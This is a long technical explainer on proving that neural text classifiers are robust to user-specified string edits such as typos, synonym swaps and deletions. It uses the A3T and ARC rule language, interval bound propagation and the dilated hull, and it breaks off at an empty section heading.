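# Certifying text classifiers against programmable string edits by abstract interpretation

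## Background: text edits, classifiers and what a certificate proves

A text classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list, such as positive or negative for a film review. Small edits that a human reader would hardly notice can change the label. An adversarial example is an input edited in this way so that the classifier mislabels it. Certification is an attempt to rule out such examples by proof. A program called the verifier takes the classifier, one input and a description of the permitted edits, and tries to prove that no permitted edit changes the label.

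Here, the user writes that description as a list of rewrite rules, such as "delete a stop word" (a very common word like "the") or "swap two neighbouring letters". Each rule has a budget, the maximum number of times it can be applied. *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2020) introduced the rule language and a training method called A3T. *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021) added ARC, a verifier for recurrent neural networks. Both methods use abstract interpretation, a way of running a program on a whole set of inputs at once. Patrick and Radhia Cousot described it in 1977 as a tool for analysing ordinary software.

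### How a small edit changes the answer

The Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a standard collection of labelled sentences from film reviews, contains the sentence "you've seen them a million times". *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) describes a character-level classifier that correctly labelled this sentence negative, but labelled it positive when "seen" was mistyped as "sern". This is an ordinary typo, since r is next to e on the keyboard.

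Rewording can do the same to classifiers that work on whole words. A classifier that Zhang and colleagues trained in the ordinary way correctly labelled an SST sentence calling a film "pretty dicey material" as negative. The label changed to positive after one synonym substitution ("becomes" for "is") and two duplications, of the word "pretty" and of the full stop. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) changed the last letter of "mood" to a capital P in a news item about a South African township, and their classifier's label changed from World, with 57% confidence, to Science/Technology, with 95%. Such edits affect people much less. The median accuracy of the crowd workers in the *HotFlip* study fell only from 87.49% to 85.71%.

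The property that a verifier tries to prove is short. Write F for the classifier, x for the input string and y for its correct label. A specification S, meaning the rules with their budgets, determines a perturbation space S(x): all the strings that the rules can make from x, including x itself. The classifier is robust on x when

F(z) = y for every z in S(x).

A certificate covers one input. Nobody proves that a classifier is robust on all text, and published figures give the share of test inputs for which the proof succeeded. Whether robustness is desirable also depends on the edit rules. If a rule allowed "bad" to replace "good", robustness would be undesirable because the label should change.

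Other definitions of robustness limit the number of edits, whatever their content, whereas a specification names the edits it permits. *CluCERT* (2025) defines a radius d such that replacing up to d tokens (words or pieces of words) does not change the prediction. *AdaptDel* (2025) measures the distance in edits, which may include insertions and deletions. *CluCERT* also compares the new prediction with the old one instead of with the correct label, so it can certify a wrong prediction.

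Since S(x) is finite, the obvious proof is to run the classifier on every string in it. For the "million times" sentence, with up to three slips onto neighbouring keys, Huang and colleagues counted 2,951 strings, which is easy to check. The largest count for any sentence in the SST test set was 1,436,026. For longer texts, enumeration is infeasible. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) let similar words replace every word of a review in IMDB, a collection of full-length film reviews, and found a median of 10^31 variants per review.

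### How a classifier turns text into scores

Neural networks compute with numbers, so the first layer maps each symbol to a fixed-length list of numbers called its embedding. A symbol is a character in some models and a word in others. A string of n symbols becomes a row of n embeddings. Replacing a symbol changes only one entry in the row. Deleting or inserting a symbol shifts every later entry by one position, which is why robustness to these edits is much harder to verify. Words with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings, but there is no particular reason for the embeddings of the letters e and r to be similar.

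A convolutional network slides a small window along the row. At each position, it uses learned weights to compute weighted sums of the numbers inside the window. It then passes each sum through a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Later layers combine the results into one score per label, called a logit, and the network predicts the label with the highest logit. A substitution affects only the windows that overlap it. Huang and colleagues worked with shallow networks of this type.

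A recurrent network processes a string from left to right and keeps a state, a vector that it updates at every symbol. The usual kind is the LSTM (long short-term memory). It starts with h₀ = 0 and computes hᵢ = LSTM(xᵢ, hᵢ₋₁) at each step, and the final state determines the logits. Two strings with the same beginning therefore have the same states until they first differ, which ARC exploits. Each LSTM step also has gates, which multiply two numbers that both depend on the input, so a verifier must handle these products as well as multiplication by fixed weights.

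Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, let every position use information from every other position. An attention layer computes a score for each pair of positions by a dot product. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the layer uses these weights to average the vectors of all positions. A single edited symbol can therefore affect the vectors at every position after one layer, and transformers stack many layers.

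### Computing with intervals

Albarghouthi's textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains abstract interpretation for networks from the beginning. The simplest version uses intervals, where [l, u] represents all the numbers from l to u. A box has one interval for each coordinate and represents a set of vectors. The verifier puts a box around the embeddings that the rules allow and propagates it through the network, replacing each operation with a version that takes and returns intervals.

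| Operation | Interval version | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | add the lower ends, add the upper ends | [1, 5] + [100, 200] = [101, 205] |
| Multiplication by a fixed weight c | multiply both ends by c; exchange them if c is negative | −2 · [1, 3] = [−6, −2] |
| ReLU | apply it to both ends | [−1, 2] becomes [0, 2] |
| tanh, an S-shaped function | apply it to both ends | [0, 1] becomes about [0, 0.76] |
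| Product of two intervals | smallest and largest of the four products of ends | [−1, 1] · [−3, −2] = [−3, 3] |
| Join | smallest interval containing both | [1, 2] joined with [10, 12] = [1, 12] |

ReLU and tanh are easy to bound because they never decrease, so the smallest and largest inputs give the smallest and largest outputs. LSTM gates and attention scores require the product rule, which Jia and colleagues worked out for text models. They also worked out a rule for softmax, where a position gets its largest possible weight when its own score is at its upper bound and all the others are at their lower bounds. A join combines the intervals from two cases, such as "the rule fired here" and "it did not", so that the verifier can continue with one interval.

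Each interval operation must be sound, meaning that if ĝ is the interval version of an operation g, then ĝ([l, u]) contains g(t) for every number t in [l, u]. When every operation is sound, the intervals computed at each layer contain every value that layer can produce from the original input intervals, up to and including the logits. This procedure is called interval bound propagation (IBP). It takes about as much computation as running the network twice, once for the lower ends and once for the upper ends.

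The intervals contain every real case but usually contain impossible ones too, so they are an over-approximation. A neuron with two inputs shows how this happens. Suppose a toy embedding has two numbers per word, (1, 2) for "movie" and (2, 4) for "film", and the rules allow either word in one position. The neuron computes ReLU(3a − b) from the two numbers a and b, so it outputs 3 − 2 = 1 for "movie" and 6 − 4 = 2 for "film".

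The verifier starts from the box with a in [1, 2] and b in [2, 4]. Multiplying by the weights puts 3a in [3, 6] and −b in [−4, −2]. Their sum lies in [−1, 4], which ReLU turns into [0, 4]. This interval contains both real outputs, as soundness requires. It also contains 4, which is impossible because it requires a = 2 and b = 2, the first number of "film" with the second number of "movie", and no word has that embedding. The interval method includes it because intervals bound each number separately and lose the relation between them. The textbook gives an extreme case in which a network adds x to −x. The sum is always zero, but for x in [0, 1] the interval method returns [−1, 1].

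More elaborate shapes preserve some of these relations. Zonotopes, which are like boxes whose sides can slant, give exactly zero in that case. They take more computation, and work on rewrite rules has mostly used intervals.

### Why a negative bound is a proof

To turn bounds on logits into a verdict, let L(z) be the classifier's highest wrong-label logit on string z minus its logit for the correct label. Ignoring ties, the classifier labels z correctly exactly when L(z) is below zero. It is therefore robust on x exactly when the maximum of L(z) over all z in S(x) is below zero.

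The verifier computes an upper bound u on that maximum, using the upper bounds of the wrong labels' logits and the lower bound of the correct label's logit. If u is below zero, every L(z) is below zero too, so the classifier answers correctly on every string that the rules can make. For example, if the wrong label's logit lies in [0.1, 0.2] and the correct one's in [0.3, 0.4], then u = 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, which is below zero, so the proof succeeds.

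If the correct logit lay in [0.15, 0.4] instead, u would be 0.05, and the verifier would have neither proved robustness nor found an error. In the toy neuron example, suppose that the classifier errs whenever the output exceeds 3, so that L is the output minus 3. The two real strings have losses of −2 and −1, so the classifier is robust. But the interval [0, 4] gives u = 1, and the proof fails because of a word that does not exist. If the threshold were 5, u would be −1 and the proof would succeed, even though the interval would still contain the impossible value.

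*SoK*, a survey of certified robustness by Li, Xie and Li (2020), calls a verifier of this kind incomplete, because "not verified" can mean either that the classifier is vulnerable or only that the bound is too loose. Complete verifiers decide every case, but the problem they solve is NP-complete, and the survey found that they did not scale to networks of common size. For text, enumeration is a complete verifier, with the drawbacks described above.

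The proofs assume that the network computes with exact real numbers, but computers round. Papers on text rarely address this assumption. Albarghouthi cites work showing that a network verified over the reals may not be robust under the computer's bit-level arithmetic.

### HotFlip and the three accuracies

Attacks, by contrast, search for a string that the classifier gets wrong. HotFlip, the attack that recurs in this literature, requires full access to the network. Ebrahimi and colleagues encode each character as a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single one marking which character it is. They then use one run of the network and one gradient computation to estimate how much each possible character replacement, or flip, at each position would raise the loss. To make several edits, HotFlip uses a beam search, which keeps a handful of the most promising strings, extends each by another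 flip, and repeats. It treats an insertion or deletion as a run of flips, because every later character in the word shifts one place to the right or left, respectively. Against an ordinarily trained news classifier, the attack had a success rate of 98.16%.

HotFlip can overlook a string that works, because its estimates are first-order approximations and the beam discards most candidates. Huang and colleagues found the "sern" typo, for example, by enumeration after HotFlip had failed to change the answer.

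With a proof method, an attack and enumeration to hand, one can measure robustness in three ways, each a percentage of the test set.

- Certified accuracy is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly and the verifier proves robust.
- Exhaustive accuracy is the share on which the classifier is correct for every string in S(x), established by trying them all. For n test inputs, Zhang and colleagues write it as (1/n) Σᵢ 1[F(z) = yᵢ for every z in S(xᵢ)], where the bracket counts 1 if the statement holds and 0 otherwise.
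- HotFlip accuracy is the share that stays correct under the attack. In the ARC experiments an input passes if the classifier is right on the original and on the five strongest variants that HotFlip returns.

Exhaustive accuracy is the true robust accuracy. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on it, because a sound verifier never certifies an input that has a misclassified variant. HotFlip accuracy is an upper bound, because HotFlip tries only a few of the strings in S(x) and may miss a misclassified one.

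Attack accuracy and certified accuracy can both differ greatly from exhaustive accuracy. Huang and colleagues trained a character-level classifier on HotFlip's own adversarial examples and tested it with up to three typos. Its HotFlip accuracy was 74.9%, but its exhaustive accuracy was 25.8%, so the attack alone overestimated the model's robustness almost threefold. Zhang and colleagues tested ARC on an ordinarily trained LSTM with up to two stop-word deletions and two synonym substitutions. HotFlip accuracy was 71.9%, close to the exhaustive accuracy of 68.9%, but certified accuracy was only 4.6% because the verifier failed to prove most of the model's robustness.

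### Training against the bound

A verifier that proves 4.6% when the truth is 68.9% is of little practical use. Two possible remedies are to improve the verifier and to change the network. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the examples as given. Adversarial training reduces the loss on the worst variant an attack can find, whose loss may be well below the true worst case. Certified training reduces the verifier's upper bound on the worst-case loss. The interval operations consist of sums, products, minima and maxima, so the bound has a gradient almost everywhere and the usual training algorithm works on it unchanged.

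In practice, researchers mix the two losses and introduce the bound gradually. Jia and colleagues minimise (1 − κ) times the ordinary loss plus κ times the upper bound. During training, they raise κ from zero while growing the input boxes from single points to full size.

On the LSTM task just described, certified training with ARC raised certified accuracy from 4.6% to 72.5%. Exhaustive accuracy rose from 68.9% to 77.0%, so part of the gain is real robustness, but most of it comes from the trained network having bounds tight enough for the verifier to prove robustness. Certified training also lowered ordinary accuracy from 84.6% to 82.5%.

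Albarghouthi reports results from 2020 showing that for any robust network, one can construct an arbitrarily similar network whose robustness can be proved with intervals. The construction probably needs exponential size, however, so the theorem does not guarantee that training will find such a network. Depth is the more immediate obstacle, because each layer loosens the bounds further. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reported no usable interval certificate for BERT, a transformer with a dozen or more layers, and attributed this to bounds that grow exponentially with depth. Tighter abstractions for transformers remain a research topic, as in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026).

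## The rule language: matches, replacements and budgets

A specification must be exact enough for a verifier to compute with and flexible enough for the people who know the task to write it. Zhang explains in *Research Statement* that earlier robustness work relied on perturbations tailored to particular attacks, such as synonym substitution, and that these fit few other situations. With rules, someone who runs a film-review classifier can require, for example, that its answers stay the same when stop words are removed and exclamation and question marks are doubled.

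### Rules and their sizes

Let Σ be the set of symbols. A rule is a pair T = (φ, f). The match condition φ takes a substring and returns 1 if the rule may rewrite it and 0 if not. The replacement function f takes a matching substring and returns the set of strings that may stand in its place. A specification is then written

S = {(T₁, δ₁), …, (Tₙ, δₙ)},

where the whole number δᵢ is the budget of rule Tᵢ.

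For ARC, Zhang and colleagues required each rule to match substrings of a single length s and replace them with strings of a single length t. In symbols, φ maps Σˢ to {0, 1}, and f maps Σˢ to sets of strings in Σᵗ. Because s and t are fixed, each use of the rule shifts the rest of the string by a known distance, t − s places.

Two of their example rules work on words. The first deletes the stop words "to" and "the", so s = 1 and t = 0:

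φ_del(x) = 1 if x is "to" or "the", and 0 otherwise; f_del(x) = {ε},

where ε is the empty string. The set returned by f_del has one member, which happens to be empty. If f_del returned a set with no members, there would be no legal replacement and the rule could never fire. The second rule has s = t = 1 and substitutes for one particular word:

φ_sub(x) = 1 if x is "movie", and 0 otherwise; f_sub(x) = {"film", "movies"}.

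Most small edits take the same form.

| Edit | s → t | Match condition | Replacements | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a stop word | 1 → 0 | the word is on a stop list | ε | "to the movie" → "to movie" |
| Substitute a synonym | 1 → 1 | the word has listed synonyms | each synonym | "movie" → "film" |
| Substitute a neighbouring key | 1 → 1 | any letter | each adjacent letter on the keyboard | "seen" → "sern" |
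| Duplicate a word | 1 → 2 | any word w | w w | "pretty" → "pretty pretty" |
| Insert a neighbouring key | 1 → 2 | any letter a | a followed by an adjacent letter | "seen" → "sewen" |
| Swap neighbours | 2 → 2 | any two letters a b | b a | "form" → "from" |

A rule has to match something before it can apply, so the user writes an insertion as the replacement of one symbol by that symbol plus a new one. Match conditions can also be much narrower than "any letter". One of Zhang and colleagues' worked examples for A3T is a rule that swaps vowels.

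Because sizes are fixed, a user sometimes has to split a rule. If "movie" may become either "film" or "motion picture", the replacements have lengths one and two, so ARC needs two rules, each with its own budget.

The lists that the rules use come from outside the language. For the A3T experiments, Zhang and colleagues took synonyms from the small English edition of PPDB, a database of paraphrases, and neighbouring keys from a map of the QWERTY keyboard.

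### Which strings a specification allows

An appendix to the A3T paper defines the perturbation space S(x) precisely. To make a string in S(x), one picks substrings of x and assigns each a rule and one of that rule's replacements, subject to four conditions.

1. Each chosen substring satisfies the match condition of the rule assigned to it.
2. No two chosen substrings overlap.
3. No rule Tᵢ fires more than δᵢ times.
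4. All the replacements happen in parallel on the original string, and every symbol outside the chosen substrings stays as it was.

Choosing no substrings at all is legal and gives x itself.

The specification {(T_del, 1), (T_sub, 1)} allows one deletion and one substitution. On the string "to the movie", the deletion rule can remove "to", remove "the" or do nothing, and the substitution rule also has three options, so there are nine possible strings. This is the running example for ARC, and *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2024) reuses both the example and the rule language unchanged for transformers in which each position can use only itself and the positions before it.

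| | Keep "movie" | Substitute "film" | Substitute "movies" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete nothing | to the movie | to the film | to the movies |
| Delete "to" | the movie | the film | the movies |
| Delete "the" | to movie | to film | to movies |

Raising the deletion budget to two adds three more strings: "movie", "film" and "movies".

One can also sort the nine strings by how often each rule fired. One string uses neither rule, two use only the deletion, two use only the substitution, and four use both. Zhang and colleagues call this splitting a decomposition. A specification with budgets δ₁ to δₙ decomposes into (δ₁ + 1) × … × (δₙ + 1) smaller ones, here 2 × 2 = 4. If rule Tᵢ fires exactly kᵢ times, the new string has length

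len(x) + Σᵢ (tᵢ − sᵢ) kᵢ.

The longest possible result comes from applying every lengthening rule as often as its budget allows and no shortening rule, so its length is len(x) + Σᵢ max(tᵢ − sᵢ, 0) δᵢ. In the example no rule lengthens the string, so the maximum length is three words.

The Python package a3t, which Zhang and colleagues published with the training method, follows the definition fairly closely. Its built-in rule classes are Sub, SubChar, Del, Ins, InsChar and Swap. It labels Sub, SubChar and Swap as length-preserving, which matters for A3T's training. To add a rule, a user writes two functions. The first, get_pos, takes the list of tokens and returns the start and end of every place where the rule may apply. The second takes the tokens and one such place and enumerates the replacements. Because get_pos receives the whole list, a rule in the package can depend on words outside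 the substring it replaces, whereas the formal φ depends only on that substring.

The package stores a specification as an ordered list of rules and budgets, although it is defined as a set. According to the package's documentation, the order affects the HotFlip attack. One sample specification gives character substitution, insertion, deletion and swapping a budget of two each, so it permits up to eight edits in one string.

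In *Towards Robust Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Software*, Zhang (2024) notes that the original implementation of ARC, when given a budget of two for word duplication, also included some cases that belong to a budget of three. Zhang corrected the code and updated the affected results. The error only loosened the bounds, so the certificates remained sound. If the code had instead omitted some strings with two duplications, ARC could have certified inputs on which the classifier was not robust.

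### How quickly the strings multiply

Consider a string of 30 letters and a single rule, swapping neighbours, with a budget of two. Using no swap gives one string. The letters form 29 neighbouring pairs, so one swap gives 29 more. There are 406 ways to choose two of the 29 pairs, but in 28 of them the pairs share a letter, which the second condition forbids. That leaves 378, and the total is

1 + 29 + 378 = 408.

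This is an upper limit, because swapping two identical letters changes nothing and different choices sometimes produce the same string. A computer can run a classifier on 408 strings almost instantly.

We now add a second rule that replaces a letter with one on a neighbouring key, also with a budget of two, and assume for simplicity that every key has five neighbours. Substitutions can apply only to letters that were not swapped.

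| Swaps | Ways to place them | Ways to substitute up to two of the other letters | Strings, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 11,026 | 11,026 |
| 1 | 29 | 9,591 | 278,139 |
| 2 | 378 | 8,256 | 3,120,768 |

The total is now about 3.4 million. For a string of 60 letters, it is about 67 million. With four edits in total, the count grows approximately with the fourth power of the length, so enumeration becomes impractical for long texts even when the budgets are small.

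Published experiments use spaces of similar size and some that are much larger. In their work on A3T, Zhang and colleagues report perturbation spaces of 68,002, 7,499,469 and 20,252,321,116 strings, each for a single input. At an assumed 10,000 strings a second, enumerating them would take about seven seconds, twelve and a half minutes and 23 days, respectively.

In the ARC experiments, Zhang and colleagues tested increasing budgets on SST2, a two-label version of the SST film reviews. They allowed up to δ word duplications and up to δ synonym substitutions, with δ from 1 to 5. At δ = 5, the largest perturbation space in the test set had about 10¹⁰ strings. They computed exhaustive accuracy only up to δ = 3 because the perturbation spaces grow with δ.

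The specification hardly changes as the number of strings grows. Going from 408 strings to 3.4 million took one extra rule, and going from δ = 1 to δ = 5 means changing two numbers. The user never sees most of the strings that the verifier has to cover, which raises the question of whether they are the right ones.

### Edits that the rules miss

Several limits follow from the definitions alone, without any experiment.

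An edit cannot apply to characters that another edit has already changed. Suppose a specification allows one swap and one neighbouring-key substitution, and a typist turns "form" into "feom" by reversing the middle letters and hitting e instead of r. The swap already uses "or", so the substitution can apply only to "f" or "m". This puts "feom" outside the perturbation space even though it exceeds neither budget, so a classifier certified on "form" could still misclassify it.

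Rules match only the original string, so one edit cannot create a match for another. Suppose one rule swaps neighbouring words and another deletes "the". These rules cannot turn "to the movie" into "movie to" by deleting "the" and then swapping the remaining words, because "to" and "movie" are not neighbours in the original string.

Parallel replacement also helps preserve meaning, because it replaces each word at most once. Synonym lists are imperfect, and without this restriction a budget of two would let a rule change "fine" to "delicate" and then "delicate" to "weak", which turns praise for a film into criticism. I think the restriction is a reasonable default for words, where a second replacement can easily change the meaning, but less so for typing errors, which do fall on the same few letters.

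A user who cares about "feom" can write the combination as a single rule. The rule has s = t = 2, matches any two letters a b, and returns every string formed by swapping them and replacing one with a character from a neighbouring key. The combined rule has its own budget. This works for any short sequence of edits that someone has anticipated, although the number of combinations grows quickly.

Each budget applies to a single rule, which makes it hard to express a limit such as "at most two edits of any kind". If the kinds of edit have the same sizes, the user can merge them into one rule with one budget. For example, a single 1 → 1 rule can list both a word's synonyms and its common misspellings. A deletion (1 → 0) and a substitution (1 → 1) cannot be merged, because each ARC rule has fixed sizes. The user could give deletion, insertion and substitution a budget of two each, but that permits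 up to six edits, so the verifier has to prove more than the user asked for and may fail as a result.

The user can work around this by running the verifier once for each way of dividing the two edits among the three rules. This takes six runs, three in which one rule gets both edits and three in which two rules get one each. If all six proofs succeed, the classifier is robust on the union of the six perturbation spaces.

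Even that union misses some strings within edit distance two, where edit distance is the smallest number of single-symbol insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into another. For example, turning "ab" into "axyb" takes two insertions in the same gap. A rule that inserts a letter after the one it matches can match "a" only once, and matching "b" puts the new letter at the end. The user would need another rule, 1 → 3, to cover this case. Certificates that work with edit distance directly, like those of *AdaptDel*, avoid the problem, but they do not distinguish harmless edits from ones that change the meaning.

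Budgets are also absolute numbers, so a specification allows as many edits in a five-word comment as in a 300-word review unless the user sets the budget according to length. Two typing errors are a lot in the comment but very few in the review.

The value of any certificate also depends on the choice of rules. A proof about stop-word deletions doesn't show that a classifier is robust to misspellings. A map of neighbouring keys on a QWERTY keyboard omits many typos made on a French keyboard, where the letters are in different places. The rules mostly can't express sentence restructuring, because a rule of fixed size would have to match the whole stretch of text that moves.

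Rules can also be too permissive. A rule that lets "bad" replace "good" can reverse a sentence's meaning, as can one that deletes stop words if the stop list contains "not". And since φ depends only on the substring, a rule that matches a single word applies to every sense of that word. For example, a rule that replaces "novel" with "book" works in "a long novel" but not in "a novel idea".

The ordinary rules are still useful. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an SST2 review whose writer was perplexed by a film's "astonishing lack of passion or uniqueness". An ordinarily trained classifier correctly labelled the review negative, but labelled it positive after two synonym substitutions changed "astonishing lack" to "astounding absence". Any reader would want the label to stay the same, and a synonym rule with a budget of two expresses that requirement.

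### A specification written for film reviews

Users can add missing rules. To show how, Zhang and colleagues looked through the most frequent short word sequences in the training reviews and wrote four rules specific to film reviews, which they combined with ordinary synonym substitution.

| Rule | Budget | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| T_review1 | 1 | replaces one of "this is", "this 's", "it is" and "it 's" with another of the four |
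| T_review2 | 1 | replaces one of "the movie", "the film", "this movie", "this film", "a movie" and "a film" with another of the six, or one of "the movies", "the films", "these movies" and "these films" with another of the four |
| T_review3 | 1 | deletes "one of" from "one of the most …" or "one of the …est" |
| T_review4 | 1 | duplicates a question mark or an exclamation mark |
| T_SubSyn | 2 | replaces a word with a synonym |

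The rules put a space before "'s" because the classifier treats it as a separate word. Every phrase in the first two rules therefore has exactly two words, as ARC's fixed sizes require. T_review2 also merges the singular and plural phrases into one rule, so they share one budget.

The four review rules can turn "the movie is one of the best !" into several strings, such as "this film is the best ! !". T_review1 does not match anything in the sentence. T_review2 gives six options because it can keep "the movie" or replace it with any of five other phrases. T_review3 can keep or delete "one of", and T_review4 can keep the single exclamation mark or double it. Together they allow 6 × 2 × 2 = 24 strings, not counting synonym substitutions.

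T_review3 should delete "one of" only when "the most" or a superlative follows, but φ has access only to the substring it matches. The obvious solution is to match four words, such as "one of the best", and return the last two, so that s = 4 and t = 2. The no-overlap condition then prevents the synonym rule from changing "best" in the same string, because "best" is part of the match. A user who also wants to cover replacing "one of the best" with "the finest" would have to write another rule.

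An LSTM trained with ARC reached a certified accuracy of 74.2% on this specification, which shows that domain rules are practical. But the example only partly answers the complaint. Zhang and colleagues could find these rules by counting because the phrases are common in ordinary reviews. An attacker looks for wording that nobody thought to list, and counting phrases in past reviews does not help much in predicting it.

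## Interval bounds for character and word substitutions

Substitutions are the easiest edits to bound because every other symbol keeps its place. In 2019, Jia and colleagues at Stanford and Huang and colleagues at DeepMind both published interval certificates for substitutions. Both groups propagate intervals through the network as described above, but they start from different sets of input vectors. The starting set determines whether the verifier can use a budget.

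### A box at every position

Jia and colleagues begin with a list S(x, i) of the words allowed at position i, including the original word. If φ(w) is the embedding of word w, the interval for its j-th coordinate at position i runs from

lᵢⱼ = min φ(w)ⱼ to uᵢⱼ = max φ(w)ⱼ, over all w in S(x, i).

This gives one box per position, and the verifier propagates all the boxes together. The intended specification sets no limit on the number of substitutions, so every word in the review may change at once. For the longest IMDB reviews, it covers as many as 10²⁷¹ variants. The boxes over-approximate this specification only by including vectors that mix the coordinates of different words, as in the "movie" and "film" example.

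Their word lists come from a counter-fitted embedding space, which is adjusted so that synonyms lie close together and antonyms far apart. Each word can be replaced by any of its eight nearest neighbours that lies within a fixed distance. At test time, a language model also rejects replacements that make the sentence much less probable. Giving all neighbouring words the same embedding would be a simpler defence and would make the classifier robust by construction, but it would also merge words with opposite meanings. Neighbours have neighbours of their own, and following these chains puts 19,122 of the 50,000 vocabulary words in one group, which contains "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

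The difficulty with the boxes is that widths add up. If a neuron computes a weighted sum with weights aₖ, the width of its output interval before the activation function is

Σₖ |aₖ| (uₖ − lₖ),

so every position that can change makes the interval wider. On a review of several hundred words, an ordinarily trained network has no chance. The table gives results on 1,000 IMDB test reviews for a convolutional network. The attack is a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of edited reviews and repeatedly changes and combines them.

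| Training | Accuracy under genetic attack, % | Certified accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9 | 0.1 |
| Random substitutions added to the data | 35.2 | 0.3 |
| Against the interval bound | 75.0 | 74.2 |

The two figures place the true robust accuracy of the network trained against the bound within a range of less than one percentage point. Its accuracy on unedited reviews was 81%, compared with 89% after ordinary training. An LSTM had a lower certified accuracy, 63.0%, and Jia and colleagues suggest that the bounds get looser along its long chain of computations. Certifying the 1,000 reviews with the convolutional network took five seconds, while the genetic attack took more than three hours.

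Certified accuracy depended heavily on two details of the training. The network passes each pre-trained word vector through a small learned layer, and the verifier draws the boxes around that layer's outputs. Training can then move the words on one list closer together or arrange them so that a box fits them tightly. Without the layer, or with boxes drawn before it, no convolutional network exceeded 52.2% certified accuracy on the development set. The boxes also have to grow gradually during training. Starting with full-size boxes reduced certified accuracy from 72.5% to 67.6% for the convolutional network, and from 62.5% to 43.7% for the LSTM. Keeping the weight of the bound constant worked slightly better than raising it gradually.

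For typing errors, however, a box at every position is much less suitable. A specification might allow any letter to change, but only three per sentence. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, point out that if any character may replace any other, the boxes contain every string of the same length. No useful classifier gives the same answer on all these strings, so the proof must fail even if the specification allows only one change.

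### The dilated hull

Huang and colleagues wanted the budget to count. They start from the M strings that differ from x by exactly one allowed substitution. Write x also for the row of embeddings of the original string, and pₘ for the row of embeddings of the m-th variant. With a budget of one, the starting set is the convex hull of x and all the pₘ, the smallest convex set that contains them. For a larger budget δ, they keep x where it is and move every other corner δ times as far away:

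z₀ = x, and zₘ = x + δ (pₘ − x) for m = 1, …, M.

The convex hull of these M + 1 vertices, called the dilated hull, contains the embedding of every string with up to δ substitutions at different positions. If a string has k ≤ δ substitutions, its embedding is x plus the k differences pₘ − x. Giving each of the k matching vertices a weight of 1/δ and x the remaining weight, 1 − k/δ, produces the same point. The weights are non-negative and add up to one, so the point lies in the hull.

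Suppose a neuron in the first layer adds one number from each of ten positions, a substitution at any position can raise that position's number by 0.1, and δ = 2. No real string can raise the sum by more than 0.2. The boxes allow all ten positions to change together, so they give an upper bound of 1.0 on the increase. At each vertex of the dilated hull, only one position has moved, by 2 × 0.1, so the hull gives the exact bound of 0.2. A proof that needs the increase to stay below 0.5 would succeed with the hull and fail with the boxes.

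The hull contains many points that no string can produce. Any point in it has the form x + Σ cₘ (pₘ − x), where the coefficients cₘ are non-negative and add up to at most δ. For a real string, every coefficient is zero or one, and no two substitutions share a position. The hull also includes:

- one position moved twice as far as its substitute, to a place where there may be no symbol at all (one coefficient of 2);
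- all ten positions moved a fifth of the way towards their substitutes (ten coefficients of 0.2);
- two different substitutes added together at the same position (two coefficients of 1).

In the example, these extra points did not loosen the bound because all the positions had the same effect. If one position instead raises the sum by 0.3 and the other nine raise it by 0.1 each, two real substitutions can add at most 0.4. The hull gives 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 because it includes a point where one letter moves twice as far as a real substitution can move it. The boxes ignore the budget, so they give 1.2 regardless of δ. At δ = 5, the true maximum is 0.7 and the hull gives 1.5, which is looser than the boxes. Both bounds are sound, so a verifier could always use the smaller one.

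### From the hull to the logits

The verifier never has to construct the hull. The first layer h₁ is a weighted sum, such as a convolution, followed by an activation function that never decreases. A weighted sum over a convex hull reaches its largest and smallest values at vertices, and the activation function preserves their order. The bounds for neuron i in the first layer are therefore

lower bound = minimum of h₁(zₘ)ᵢ over m = 0, …, M,

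upper bound = maximum of h₁(zₘ)ᵢ over m = 0, …, M.

From the second layer on, the verifier uses ordinary interval arithmetic. Raising the budget δ moves the vertices further out but adds no new ones, so the amount of computation a proof takes does not depend on δ.

Huang and colleagues say this takes as much computation as two forward passes through the network, which is true only of the later layers. The early part of the network has to process every single-substitution variant, as Abad Rocamora and colleagues note, and a long text with a large alphabet can have tens of thousands of them. This still takes far less computation than enumeration, because the number of variants with one edit grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

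The change from hull to intervals also loosens the bound in a way that doesn't appear in the ten-position example, because the neuron there takes input from all ten positions. Suppose two neurons take input from five positions each. The bound for each neuron is 0.2, since the two substitutions could both fall within its window. If the next layer adds the two neurons, interval arithmetic gives 0.4, as though each window had its own budget of two. In a convolution with windows of five symbols and δ = 3, the hull allows the equivalent of three changes in every window, and the boxes allow five. If all substitutions cause equal shifts, averaging over all the windows gives a bound for the hull that is three-fifths of the bound for the boxes, regardless of sentence length.

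It therefore matters where the verifier takes its first intervals. Huang and colleagues' published formula takes them after the first layer, but Abad Rocamora and colleagues describe the method as taking them after the pooling layer, which averages over the whole text. Taking them after pooling would keep a single budget for the sentence, but checking the vertices would then guarantee only the upper bound. An average of several ReLUs can be lower between the vertices than at any of them, so the minimum over the vertices might not be a valid lower bound.

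For training, Huang and colleagues combine the ordinary loss with the loss on the worst logits that the bounds permit:

L = κ ℓ(z, y) + (1 − κ) ℓ(ẑ(δ), y).

Here ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, a standard measure of classification error, and z is the ordinary logits. ẑ(δ) contains the lower bound on the logit of the correct label y and the upper bound on the logit of every other label. Training starts at κ = 1, which is ordinary training, and lowers κ linearly to 0.25, where the bound has three quarters of the weight. Jia and colleagues instead use κ as the weight on the bound, and in their IMDB experiments it reached 0.8.

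### What the hull achieved on short texts

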